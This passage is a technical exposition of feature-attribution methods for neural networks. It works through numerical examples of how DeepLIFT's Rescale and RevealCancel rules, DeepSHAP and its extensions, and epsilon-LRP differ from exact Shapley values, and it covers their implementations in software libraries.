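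| Rescale rule | 2 | 1 | −2 | 5/3 |
| RevealCancel rule | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Exact Shapley value | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 | 0 |

RevealCancel's total error is a fifth of the Rescale rule's. The error is smaller because RevealCancel, unlike Rescale, evaluates the ReLU at a sum of −2, which is its input when only x₃ of the three features has switched.

The result still differs from the exact values because x₁ and x₂ form one player and have to switch together. The two-player game therefore leaves out the two of the six orders that put x₃ between them. Averaging the changes over the other four orders gives 5/4, 3/4 and −1. RevealCancel then makes a second approximation by dividing the joint contribution of x₁ and x₂, which is 2, in proportion to their weighted changes. This turns 5/4 and 3/4 into 4/3 and 2/3. The value for x₁ is correct only by coincidence, because leaving out two orders lowers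 it by 1/12 and the proportional division raises it by the same amount.

In the two-unit network from the previous section, the second unit is ReLU(2x₂ + x₃ − 1), and both of its input changes are positive. The negative group is empty, so RevealCancel reduces to the Rescale rule, as it does for any unit whose input contributions all have the same sign, even if they saturate it. RevealCancel gives the network attributions of 4/3, 11/3 and 2, compared with exact Shapley values of 4/3, 23/6 and 11/6. The Rescale rule gave 2, 4 and 1.

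### Partitions of a unit's inputs

Chen and colleagues classify these approximations by K, the number of groups they divide the inputs into. The Rescale rule uses one group, and RevealCancel uses two, split by whether each input's weighted change is above a threshold t = 0.

The definition also allows other thresholds and more groups. Each group is either switched or unswitched, so computing Shapley values for K groups requires the nonlinearity's output for all 2ᴷ combinations. The Rescale rule needs two outputs per unit, RevealCancel needs four, and ten groups would need 1,024.

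Using more groups does not always bring the result closer to the Shapley value. One example is the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅) with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. x₅ lowers the output by 1 unless it switches first, which happens in one-fifth of the orders, so its exact Shapley value is −4/5. Starting from the Rescale rule, we can separate x₅ from the positive inputs and then divide the positive inputs further.

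| Groups | Values of the ReLU needed | Attribution of x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| All five together (Rescale) | 2 | −1 |
| Four positive inputs; x₅ (RevealCancel) | 4 | −1/2 |
| Two positive pairs; x₅ | 8 | −2/3 |
| One positive pair; two single positives; x₅ | 16 | −3/4 |
| Each input alone (exact) | 32 | −4/5 |

The Rescale rule is closer than RevealCancel to the exact value for x₅, and also for the four positive inputs. Their exact values are 0.95 each, while the Rescale rule gives 1 and RevealCancel gives 0.875. RevealCancel is further off because its two-player game puts x₅ first in half of the orders instead of one-fifth. With n positive inputs instead of four, the exact value for the negative one is −n/(n + 1), which approaches the Rescale value of −1 as n grows, while RevealCancel still gives −1/2. A unit in a real network may have hundreds of inputs, and a random order then almost never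 places all the positive changes before or after all the negative ones, which are the only two cases RevealCancel considers.

The choice of groups matters as well as their number. In their 2019 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, which, judging by its name, splits the inputs at the mean of their weighted changes instead of at zero. They used the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), a baseline of zeros, and 100 inputs with each feature drawn at random from the integers between −1,000 and 1,000. For each input, they measured the mean absolute difference between each rule's attributions and the exact Shapley values. RevealCancel-Mean was much closer to the exact values than the Rescale rule and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel, with no increase in asymptotic complexity.

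This was a direct but very small test against the exact values. With four inputs, a group has at most four members, so grouping leaves out relatively few orders. The result doesn't show which rule is closer in a wide layer, or how the errors combine over many layers. The paper used the Rescale rule for most of its other experiments and called for more tests of RevealCancel.

DeepLIFT's error is systematic with either rule, so repeating the calculation does not reduce it. The survey by Chen and colleagues therefore classes both versions as biased estimators of baseline Shapley values. It reports that Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation had lower bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study. That method sends probability distributions through the layers instead of single activations, and it requires many more evaluations of the network.

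### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on handwritten digits and simulated DNA by checking whether the attributions identified the right parts of the input. They did not compare the attributions with exact Shapley values in either experiment.

The digit experiment used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Each pixel was scored by its attribution for the original digit minus its attribution for the target digit. The pixels with the largest positive scores were then erased, up to 157 of the 784, or 20% of the image. Success was measured by how far this shifted the network's log-odds from the original digit toward the target, over 1,000 test images of the original digit.

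RevealCancel did better than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with the Rescale rule in various layers worsened the results. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input, which suggested to Shrikumar and colleagues that saturated units and thresholds cause few problems on this dataset. If so, RevealCancel's advantage probably came from its treatment of cancelling inputs. But the test also suits DeepLIFT in that erasing a pixel sets it to zero, its value in the reference image, which is the kind of change that the attributions describe.

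In the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random positions in artificial sequences of 200 letters. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a network with three outputs, for the presence of GATA1, of TAL1 and of both. The reference was the background frequency of each letter.

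For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and compared the strength of each match with its total attribution. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 output and low scores for the GATA1 output, with higher scores for stronger matches. For the output that detects both, it should score both motifs highly, and higher still when they appear together. This output resembles the minimum network because one motif is of little use without the other.

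On that output, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or below, even though the sequence contained both motifs. RevealCancel never did, whether applied to all layers or only the fully connected one. Gradient-times-input scores also jumped at a certain match strength and barely increased beyond it, so some weak matches looked too important. RevealCancel's scores fell into tiers because the rule spreads the credit for a motif's presence over all its copies in the sequence.

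### Noise below a threshold

For DNA, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer produced less noise than using RevealCancel everywhere. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional units act as motif detectors, which should respond only when enough of a motif is present. If a unit stays off, the small changes in its input may be chance resemblances that should receive no credit.

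For the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) with the input (3, 2) and a baseline of zeros, the sum rises from −2 at the baseline to −1 at the input. The unit is off in both cases, so the Rescale rule gives both features 0. RevealCancel also evaluates the unit with x₁ at 3 and x₂ still at 0. The sum is then 1 and the unit turns on, so the attributions are 1/2 and −1/2.

These are also the exact Shapley values, since each group has only one member. Someone who prefers 0 and 0 is therefore judging that the Shapley values give credit to noise for this purpose, not that the Rescale rule approximates them better in such units. That judgement can be reasonable when the mixed input, with x₁ switched and x₂ not, is unlike anything the detector would meet in practice. It would be wrong for the minimum network when i₁ is the smaller input. The ReLU is also off in both runs there, but i₂ matters because of the cancellation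 inside the ReLU.

### Software

The original library, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, can apply RevealCancel in all layers, Rescale in all layers, or the mixture from the DNA experiment, which is its default for genomics. Its documentation lists Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14 as the tested versions, and its automatic conversion supports only a few types of layer. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code was last updated in April 2022.

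The more recent R package innsight lets users select either rule, with Rescale as the default. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes it as the first R package for this family of methods. It accepts models from the R libraries torch, keras and neuralnet, which it first converts to its own format.

Most other libraries offer only Rescale. Captum's documentation lists RevealCancel as planned for a later release, and tangermeme also uses Rescale. According to kundajelab, DeepExplain, a library by Ancona and colleagues, and the DeepSHAP implementation in the SHAP library also implement only Rescale. These programs rely on ordinary backpropagation, which passes back one number per unit, whereas RevealCancel needs two and also changes the treatment of linear layers.

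Captum averages over the two orders of switching for certain two-input operations, including products and minimums. If a programmer writes the minimum of 5 and 3 as a single call to PyTorch's minimum function, Captum gives each input 3/2. If the programmer builds the same function from a subtraction and a ReLU, Captum gives them 0 and 3. The two networks always have the same output, so this version of DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

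## DeepSHAP: chaining Shapley values through the layers

Captum's rule for the minimum of two inputs is a special case of a more general method called DeepSHAP. A network consists of simple operations, and for many of them we can compute exact Shapley values with little compute. Lundberg and Lee proposed computing these values one operation at a time, converting them into multipliers, and combining the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule. They considered DeepLIFT's own rules intuitive but heuristic, and wanted to derive the multipliers from Shapley values instead.

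### From components to the network

Lundberg and Lee describe DeepSHAP with four equations. In their example, features x₁ and x₂ feed two components with outputs h₁ and h₂, which feed a final component with output z. The baseline is the average over the data, which they write as E[·].

The first equation treats the final component on its own. Its players are h₁ and h₂, and φ(hⱼ, z) is the Shapley value of hⱼ in that small game. Dividing by the change in hⱼ gives a multiplier:

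m(hⱼ, z) = φ(hⱼ, z) / (hⱼ − E[hⱼ]).

The second equation does the same for the earlier components, with the features as players:

m(xᵢ, hⱼ) = φ(xᵢ, hⱼ) / (xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

DeepLIFT's chain rule then combines the two sets of multipliers, and the last equation converts the result back into an attribution:

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, hⱼ) · m(hⱼ, z)

φ(xᵢ, z) ≈ m(xᵢ, z) · (xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

Only the last equation is approximate, and Lundberg and Lee label it a linear approximation. It treats the slope of z with respect to each hⱼ as constant, regardless of how much hⱼ changes or the value of the other component. For a fixed baseline input, the attributions still have the right sum because the chain rule preserves efficiency.

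DeepSHAP needs components whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Lundberg and Lee name linear functions, activation functions with a single input, and max pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values. For a linear function, the multipliers are the weights, as in DeepLIFT's Linear rule. For a function of one input, the efficiency property requires the Rescale multiplier. With the same baseline, DeepSHAP therefore gives the same attributions as the Rescale rule unless the network contains max pooling. Chen and colleagues take a similar view in their 2022 paper. They define the original DeepSHAP as DeepLIFT with the average of the data as its baseline, and they find the original description too brief and informal to show exactly how the two methods differ.

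Treating a weighted sum and the ReLU after it as one component would remove the Rescale rule's error within the unit, but this amounts to giving each input its own group, so it takes the same exponential amount of computation.

### Exact parts and an inexact whole

Chaining exact Shapley values for each component does not always give exact values for the network. Suppose y = (x₁ + x₂)² and z = y², with the input (1, 2) and an all-zeros baseline. In the first stage, y is 1 if only x₁ has switched from its baseline to its input value, 4 if only x₂ has, and 9 if both have. The Shapley values are 3 and 6, so both features have a multiplier of 3. In the second stage, y is the only player and z rises from 0 to 81, so the multiplier is 81/9 = 9. Chaining the stages gives each feature a multiplier of 27, and so attributions of 27 and 54, whereas the Shapley values of the whole function, (x₁ + x₂)⁴,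 are 33 and 48.

The two orders of switching show where the difference comes from.

| Order | Feature switching | Change in y | Slope of z over that step | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ first | x₂ | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| x₂ first | x₂ | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| x₂ first | x₁ | 5 | 13 | 65 |

DeepSHAP multiplies the average change that x₁ makes to y by the average slope of z over the whole change in y, which gives 3 × 9 = 27. The true average effect of x₁ is (1 + 65)/2 = 33, because x₁ makes its larger change when y is already at 4 and z is much steeper. For x₂, the average slope of 9 is too steep, so DeepSHAP gives 54 when the true average effect is 48.

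This error comes from chaining the components, so better rules for individual components cannot remove it. The chain is exact if the later component is linear, since the slope is then the same at every step. It is also exact if each component depends on only one feature and each feature feeds only one component, because switching the feature then has the same effect as switching the component's output. Errors can arise when a nonlinear component follows one that combines several features, which is the case for almost every hidden unit in an ordinary network.

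### The maximum of several inputs

Max pooling is common in image networks, and Lundberg and Lee describe it as an open problem for DeepLIFT. Their Max SHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values for a maximum without trying every combination of inputs. It sorts the inputs and calculates how likely each one is to raise the maximum when the inputs switch in a random order. For M inputs, the time grows with M² instead of M·2ᴹ. A 3-by-3 pooling window has nine inputs, so M² is 81 and M·2ᴹ is 4,608.

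If all the inputs have the same baseline, we can calculate the Shapley values by hand. Suppose three men win a dollar for every question that the best of them answers correctly. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5. The first two men both scored at least 4, so they share the first $4 equally. Only the first man scored more than 4, so he also gets the last dollar. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

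Lundberg and Lee told this story to 52 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the credit. The answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with the attributions from DeepLIFT or LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input. The study covered only a single maximum, so it did not test the chaining step. The participants were also dividing money, so they may have been judging what was fair more than what caused the result.

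In a network, the inputs to a maximum usually have different baseline values, and some may fall while others rise. We can still divide the credit level by level. For a level t, let p be the number of inputs that rise past t between the baseline and the actual input, and q the number that fall below it. If any input is above t in both runs, the maximum always exceeds t and no input gets credit for that level. Otherwise, a rising input changes whether the maximum exceeds t only if all q falling inputs have already switched to their actual values and no other rising input has. Its share per unit of height is therefore q!(p − 1)!/(p + q)!, and by the same reasoning a falling input gets −p!(q − 1)!/(p + q)!. If one input rises from 0 to 5 while another falls from 4 to 0, the shares are 1/2 and −1/2 up to level 4, and the first input gets all the credit for the last unit. The Shapley values are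 3 and −2, which sum to the change of 1 in the maximum.

Captum uses a simpler rule for max pooling. If the output rises, it assigns the whole change to the input that is largest in the actual run, and if the output falls, to the input that is largest in the baseline run. The chosen input must have changed in either case, so the code never divides by zero and efficiency holds. But this rule would give the three men 5, 0 and 0.

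For a call to PyTorch's two-input maximum function, Captum does compute the exact Shapley values. A programmer could therefore build a maximum of three values from two such calls, and the result would depend on how they nested them. With a baseline of zeros and inputs 5, 4 and 3, the attributions are:

| Way of computing the maximum | Input 5 | Input 4 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling layer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
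| max(max(5, 4), 3) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| max(5, max(4, 3)) | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the second row, every component is exact, yet the input of 3 gets more credit than the input of 4. This is because the outer call treats max(5, 4) as a single player, so the inputs 5 and 4 split one player's credit, while the input of 3 does not share its credit.

### Implementation invariance

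Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to any method that behaves in this way. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. Two networks that give the same output for every input should therefore receive the same attributions. If an architecture has more parameters than it needs, two training runs could produce different weights for the same function, and the explanations would differ for no good reason.

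Their counterexample consists of two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0.

At the input (3, 1) with an all-zeros baseline, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so its Rescale multiplier is 1/2. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, and the attributions are 3/2 and −1/2. In g, the sum inside ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are 2 and −1.

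| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule, network f | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Rescale rule, network g | 2 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley value, both networks | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, both networks | 3/2 | −1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say holds for derivatives but not for slopes over finite steps. However, finite slopes do combine exactly when every function in the chain has a single input, because Δh cancels in (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg). The formula they print as an inequality has this form, so it is an equality whenever Δh is not zero. The problem arises when units have several inputs. The Rescale rule measures a unit's slope while all its inputs change together, then applies that slope to each input separately. Moving the threshold on x₁ from one unit to another changes which inputs share a slope.

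Computing exact Shapley values for larger components would fix the problem for this pair of networks, but not in general. If we treat the outer sum and its ReLU as one component, g also gets attributions of 3/2 and −1/2. But (x₁ + x₂)⁴ gets 33 and 48 when we treat it as one component, and 27 and 54 when we treat it as two successive squares, even though we compute exact Shapley values for each square.

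Exact Shapley values for the whole network do satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the network's outputs for the mixed inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as having this property and DeepLIFT and LRP as lacking it. Sundararajan and colleagues instead propose integrated gradients, which also has the property and usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. They consider Shapley values to require too much computation, and suspect that mixed inputs unlike anything in the training data could distort the results.

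In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues extend DeepSHAP to chains of different kinds of model, under the name G-DeepSHAP, and concede that the method may violate implementation invariance and other desirable axioms. They argue that the methods that satisfy the axioms do so only when run to completion, which is often intractable, and that a fast approximation can still help to debug a model or pick out findings that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an axiomatic method to completion or using a model simple enough to understand directly. They also cite a study by Sixt and colleagues, which found that many modified forms of backpropagation, but not DeepLIFT, produce explanations that do not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

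People still usually choose DeepSHAP for its speed. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses it to search a network for faulty neurons, because a backward pass can score neurons throughout the network without sampling. The objection is somewhat weaker here, because someone repairing a particular network wants to know about its internal units, and two implementations of the same function can have different faulty neurons. It is stronger when the explanation is for a loan applicant, who has no interest in how the bank implemented its model.

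### Many baselines instead of an average one

The original DeepSHAP also had a problem with its average baseline, which relies on two assumptions. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S. To simplify it, they first assume that the features are independent, so that we can fill in the absent ones from the data and average the outputs. They then assume that the model is linear, so that we can average the absent features first and run the model only once.

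The second assumption fails even for f(x) = x². Let x = 2, and suppose the data contain two baselines, −1 and 1. Their average is 0, and the attribution relative to 0 is 4 − 0 = 4. But the output is 1 at each baseline, so the attribution relative to either one is 4 − 1 = 3, and the average attribution is also 3. This average is the correct interventional Shapley value, since the output for x exceeds the average output over the data by 3.

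Chen and colleagues corrected this in their 2019 workshop paper with a short proof. When absent features come from a set of baselines, v(S) is the average of the values v_b(S) for the individual baselines b. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences in v, so we can take the average over baselines outside the sum:

φᵢ = (1/|D|) Σ_b φᵢ(b),

where D is the set of baselines and φᵢ(b) is the baseline Shapley value of feature i for baseline b.

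We have to average the attributions, not the multipliers. In the example, the multiplier is (4 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1 for the baseline −1 and (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 for the baseline 1. The average multiplier and the average difference are both 2, so their product is 4 again.

An average can also be a meaningless input. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that averaging a gender variable gives a value halfway between female and male, which never occurs in the data. Using real people as baselines avoids this, although inputs that mix their features with those of the person being explained can still be implausible.

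Averaging over baselines removes the error from using the average baseline, but not the error from chaining. For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at the input (2, 1, 2), the Rescale rule gives 2, 1 and −2 with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), and 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with a baseline of (0, 0, 2). These average to 4/3, 2/3 and −1, while the exact Shapley values average to 11/12, 2/3 and −7/12. The errors for x₂ cancel, but the average is 5/12 too high for x₁ and 5/12 too low for x₃.

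Current software follows the corrected version. The SHAP library's DeepExplainer averages over a set of background samples, so its attributions sum to the output minus the average output on those samples. Computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the error in the estimated average output falls as the inverse square root of that number. The documentation describes 100 samples as good and 1,000 as very good, and advises against using the whole training set. Chen and colleagues likewise found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions. Captum's version, DeepLiftShap, requires more than one baseline. With 1,000 baselines the method needs more than one or two passes, but the number of passes still does not depend on the number of features.

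Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the samples by grouping the data by characteristics that people cannot easily change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with others in the same group. In their mortality data, they used a standard clustering algorithm to form eight groups and examined the group of men aged 62 to 75. They replaced each man's most influential features with the group's average values and measured how much the prediction changed. Baselines from the same group identified the influential features much better than baselines from the whole population.

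Chen and colleagues compared a black baseline with 1,000 training images on CIFAR-10, using a network with a test accuracy of 75.56%. They chose pictures of a plane, a horse and an ostrich that contained black objects, sorted the pixels into ten bands of brightness, and added up the size of the attributions in each band. They found the same bias against dark pixels in integrated gradients and in IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling feature orders. IME does not chain multipliers, so the bias must come from the baseline.

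### Chains of different models

A prediction often depends on a series of models. A bank's model might use a credit score, for example, which may come from another company's model. G-DeepSHAP treats each model in a series h₁, …, hₖ as a component. It first attributes the final output to the inputs of hₖ. If one of those inputs is the output of an earlier model, the method divides that input's attribution by the input's difference from its baseline, and uses the result as a multiplier for the earlier model.

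Each type of model can use its own attribution method. Chen and colleagues use exact Shapley values for linear models, TreeSHAP (a fast exact algorithm) for decision trees and the Rescale rule for neural networks. They prove that the attributions at every stage sum to the change in the final output if each model's method satisfies efficiency. The proof is the same as for multipliers, except that an unchanged input must also receive zero attribution, because they set the quotient to zero in that case. All the methods they use meet this condition.

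The theorem guarantees only the sum of the attributions. Suppose a credit company computes a score c = 2x₁ + x₂, and a bank feeds it into a decision tree with its own feature x₃. The tree outputs 0 if c is 3 or less. If c is above 3, it outputs 10 when x₃ is above 0 and 4 otherwise. The applicant has the values (1, 2, 1) and the baseline is all zeros, so c rises from 0 to 4. In the bank's model, the score alone raises the output to 4, x₃ alone has no effect, and together they raise it to 10. The exact Shapley values at this stage are therefore 7 for the score and 3 for x₃. The credit company then splits the 7 equally between x₁ and x₂, giving each 3.5, because each added 2 to the score.

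| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-DeepSHAP | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley value of the whole series | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The bank's calculation treats the score as a single player, so the score switches before x₃ in half of the orders. In the full series of models, the score passes 3 only after both x₁ and x₂ have switched, which happens before x₃ switches in only a third of the orders. So x₃ deserves less credit than the bank's calculation gives it, even though the attributions add up to the correct total and both companies have explained their own models exactly.

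This example follows Chen and colleagues' procedure for companies that keep their models secret. The bank sends each score's attribution to the company that produced the score. That company divides the attribution among the features it used and returns the results. No company has to share its model, but they all have to use the same baselines. A method that runs the whole series of models on mixed inputs would need access to every model.

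Chen and colleagues simulated such a series with the HELOC dataset of home equity loan applications. A tree model computed a fraud score from three features, a neural network computed a credit score from nine, and another tree model, representing the bank's, combined the scores with the other ten features. The bank's model was only moderately accurate, with an ROC AUC of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explained its predictions for 1,000 applications using 100 baselines. It relied heavily on both scores, but an applicant would learn very little from that. When they traced the scores back to their features, they found that the fraud score depended strongly on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

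To evaluate the attributions, they replaced each applicant's five most positive or most negative features with baseline values and measured the change in the prediction. G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as the best alternatives, IME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression), and was several orders of magnitude faster. It performed much better than LIME and was about ten times faster.

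In the digit experiment, a convolutional network extracted 100 features from each image, and a tree model used them to decide whether the digit was a zero, with 99.8% accuracy. Chen and colleagues explained five images at a time against 100 baseline images, and repeated this 20 times. They gave each competing method 100,000 samples. When they replaced the top 10% of positive or negative pixels with average values, G-DeepSHAP outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME. It was also an order of magnitude faster than all three.

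A series can also end with a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later surveys, after converting the body weights in the 2011–2014 data from kilograms to pounds. The model associated higher weight with lower mortality, so the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions for people who had died, and attributions for the loss revealed the mistake. Among survivors, the inflated weights made the model's correct predictions more confident, so the mistake was not clearly visible.

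### Testing against exact values

These experiments test whether the attributions identify influential features, not whether they are close to the Shapley values. In the 2019 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues explained a neural network feeding a tree model, and DeepSHAP scored slightly higher than IME and KernelSHAP when they restored features in order of importance. They suspect that sampling noise lowered the other two methods' scores. But IME and KernelSHAP, unlike DeepSHAP, converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows, and a chaining error that doesn't change the order of the features would not affect the score.

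The original SHAP paper does not settle the question either. In its digit experiment, attributions closer to the Shapley values better identified which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, but Lundberg and Lee computed the SHAP values in that experiment with KernelSHAP and 50,000 samples. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) applies DeepExplainer to a problem in quantum physics and describes it as exact for linear models and accurate in many practical settings. Exactness for linear models follows from the equations, but checking the accuracy claim would require exact Shapley values for realistic networks, which have rarely been available.

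Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, also complain that researchers have had to test estimators such as DeepSHAP on toy networks or other kinds of model, and that the results may not carry over to realistic networks, particularly if features interact strongly. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact Shapley values of a network. To bound the value of feature i, it splits the sets of other features into those that contain some feature j and those that do not. Feature j switches before feature i in half of all orders, so each group has a total weight of 1/2. VeriSHAP then uses neural network verification techniques to bound how much feature i can change the output within each group, and splits the groups further until the bounds are tight enough.

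For a linear model, the first bounds are already exact because feature i has the same effect in every group. For a ReLU network, the algorithm can stop splitting a group once all its mixed inputs lie in the same linear region. Boetius and colleagues report that the algorithm can handle search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods, and they use it to evaluate approximate estimators. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

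## When epsilon-LRP, gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT agree

Unlike DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, LRP has no explicit baseline and divides the output itself among the features, using a single run of the network. Yet one standard form, epsilon-LRP, gives exactly the same attributions as gradient-times-input in some networks and the same as DeepLIFT in others. In other networks, the attributions can differ even in whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

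### Relevance and the epsilon rule

LRP gives every unit a relevance, which is the part of the output that it attributes to that unit. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself. Each unit j then passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the units that feed it. Unit j computes a weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i, and outputs h(zⱼ). The basic rule from Bach and colleagues, often called the z-rule or LRP-0, divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions:

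R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A unit that feeds several others sums the relevance it receives from them. The function h doesn't appear in the rule, because Rⱼ already includes its effect.

The shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99.9, the sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 1,000 and −999 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

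R(i ← j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ,

where ε is a small positive number and sign(0) counts as 1.

In the running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at the input (2, 1, 2), the sum and the output are both 1. Epsilon-LRP with a negligible ε divides the output's relevance of 1 in proportion to each feature's term in the sum, so the attributions are 2, 1 and −2. The ReLU's derivative is 1 at this input, so the gradient is (1, 1, −1) and gradient-times-input also gives 2, 1 and −2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave the same attributions with an all-zeros baseline.

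This example has no bias. A bias is included in the denominator and receives part of the relevance, so the inputs together receive only Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). The two-unit network from the section on the Rescale rule, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ + x₃ − 1) and output h₁ + 2h₂, has a bias of −1 in h₂. At the input (2, 1, 2) the output is 7, so h₁ has a relevance of 1 and h₂ has 6.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias |
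|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received from h₁ | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Received from h₂ | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

The features receive 9 in total, 2 more than the output, because the bias receives −2. The Rescale rule gave the features 2, 4 and 1, which sum to 7.

Sarpong and Commey say that LRP satisfies efficiency by construction, but this holds only if biases count as recipients of relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore write the property with an approximate equality sign in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bach and colleagues let the user redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. This restores the total, but the result no longer matches gradient-times-input.

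### The modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues made the methods comparable by writing each of them as a sum over paths. In ordinary backpropagation, every path from a feature to the output contributes the product of its weights and of the derivatives h′(z) of the units along it. The modified gradient, written ∂ᵍ, replaces each h′(z) with another slope g(z):

∂ᵍf/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights) · (product of the slopes g(z)).

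The definition covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, as long as the network does not multiply activations together. Each method is then defined by the slope it uses and the quantity by which it multiplies the result.

| Method | Slope g(z) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | h′(z) | xᵢ |
| Epsilon-LRP, negligible ε | h(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | [h(z) − h(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

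The row for DeepLIFT (Proposition 2 in the paper) follows directly from its definitions, because the multipliers of a linear layer are its weights and the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives. The row for epsilon-LRP (Proposition 1) needs a proof, because LRP passes back amounts of relevance instead of slopes.

Write aᵢ for the activation of unit i, or for the value of the feature if i is a feature. The claim is that every unit satisfies

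Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂ᵍf/∂aᵢ, with g(z) = h(z)/z.

It holds for the output unit, whose relevance is the output and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now assume that it holds for every unit j in some layer, and take a unit i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ
= Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂ᵍf/∂aⱼ
= aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [h(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · ∂ᵍf/∂aⱼ
= aᵢ · ∂ᵍf/∂aᵢ.

The first line is the epsilon rule with ε set to zero, and the second uses the assumption. The third replaces aⱼ with h(zⱼ), and the last applies the chain rule for the modified gradient. Repeating this step down to the features gives attributions of xᵢ · ∂ᵍf/∂xᵢ. The slope h(z)/z arises because each unit's relevance is proportional to its output h(z) and the rule divides that relevance by the unit's input z.

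The sum zⱼ in the proof includes the bias once. Ancona and colleagues' proof also does this correctly, but the rule printed in their main text puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. When zⱼ is zero and h(0) = 0, the ratio is 0/0, but its limit is the ordinary derivative h′(0), so the slope stays bounded even without a stabilizer.

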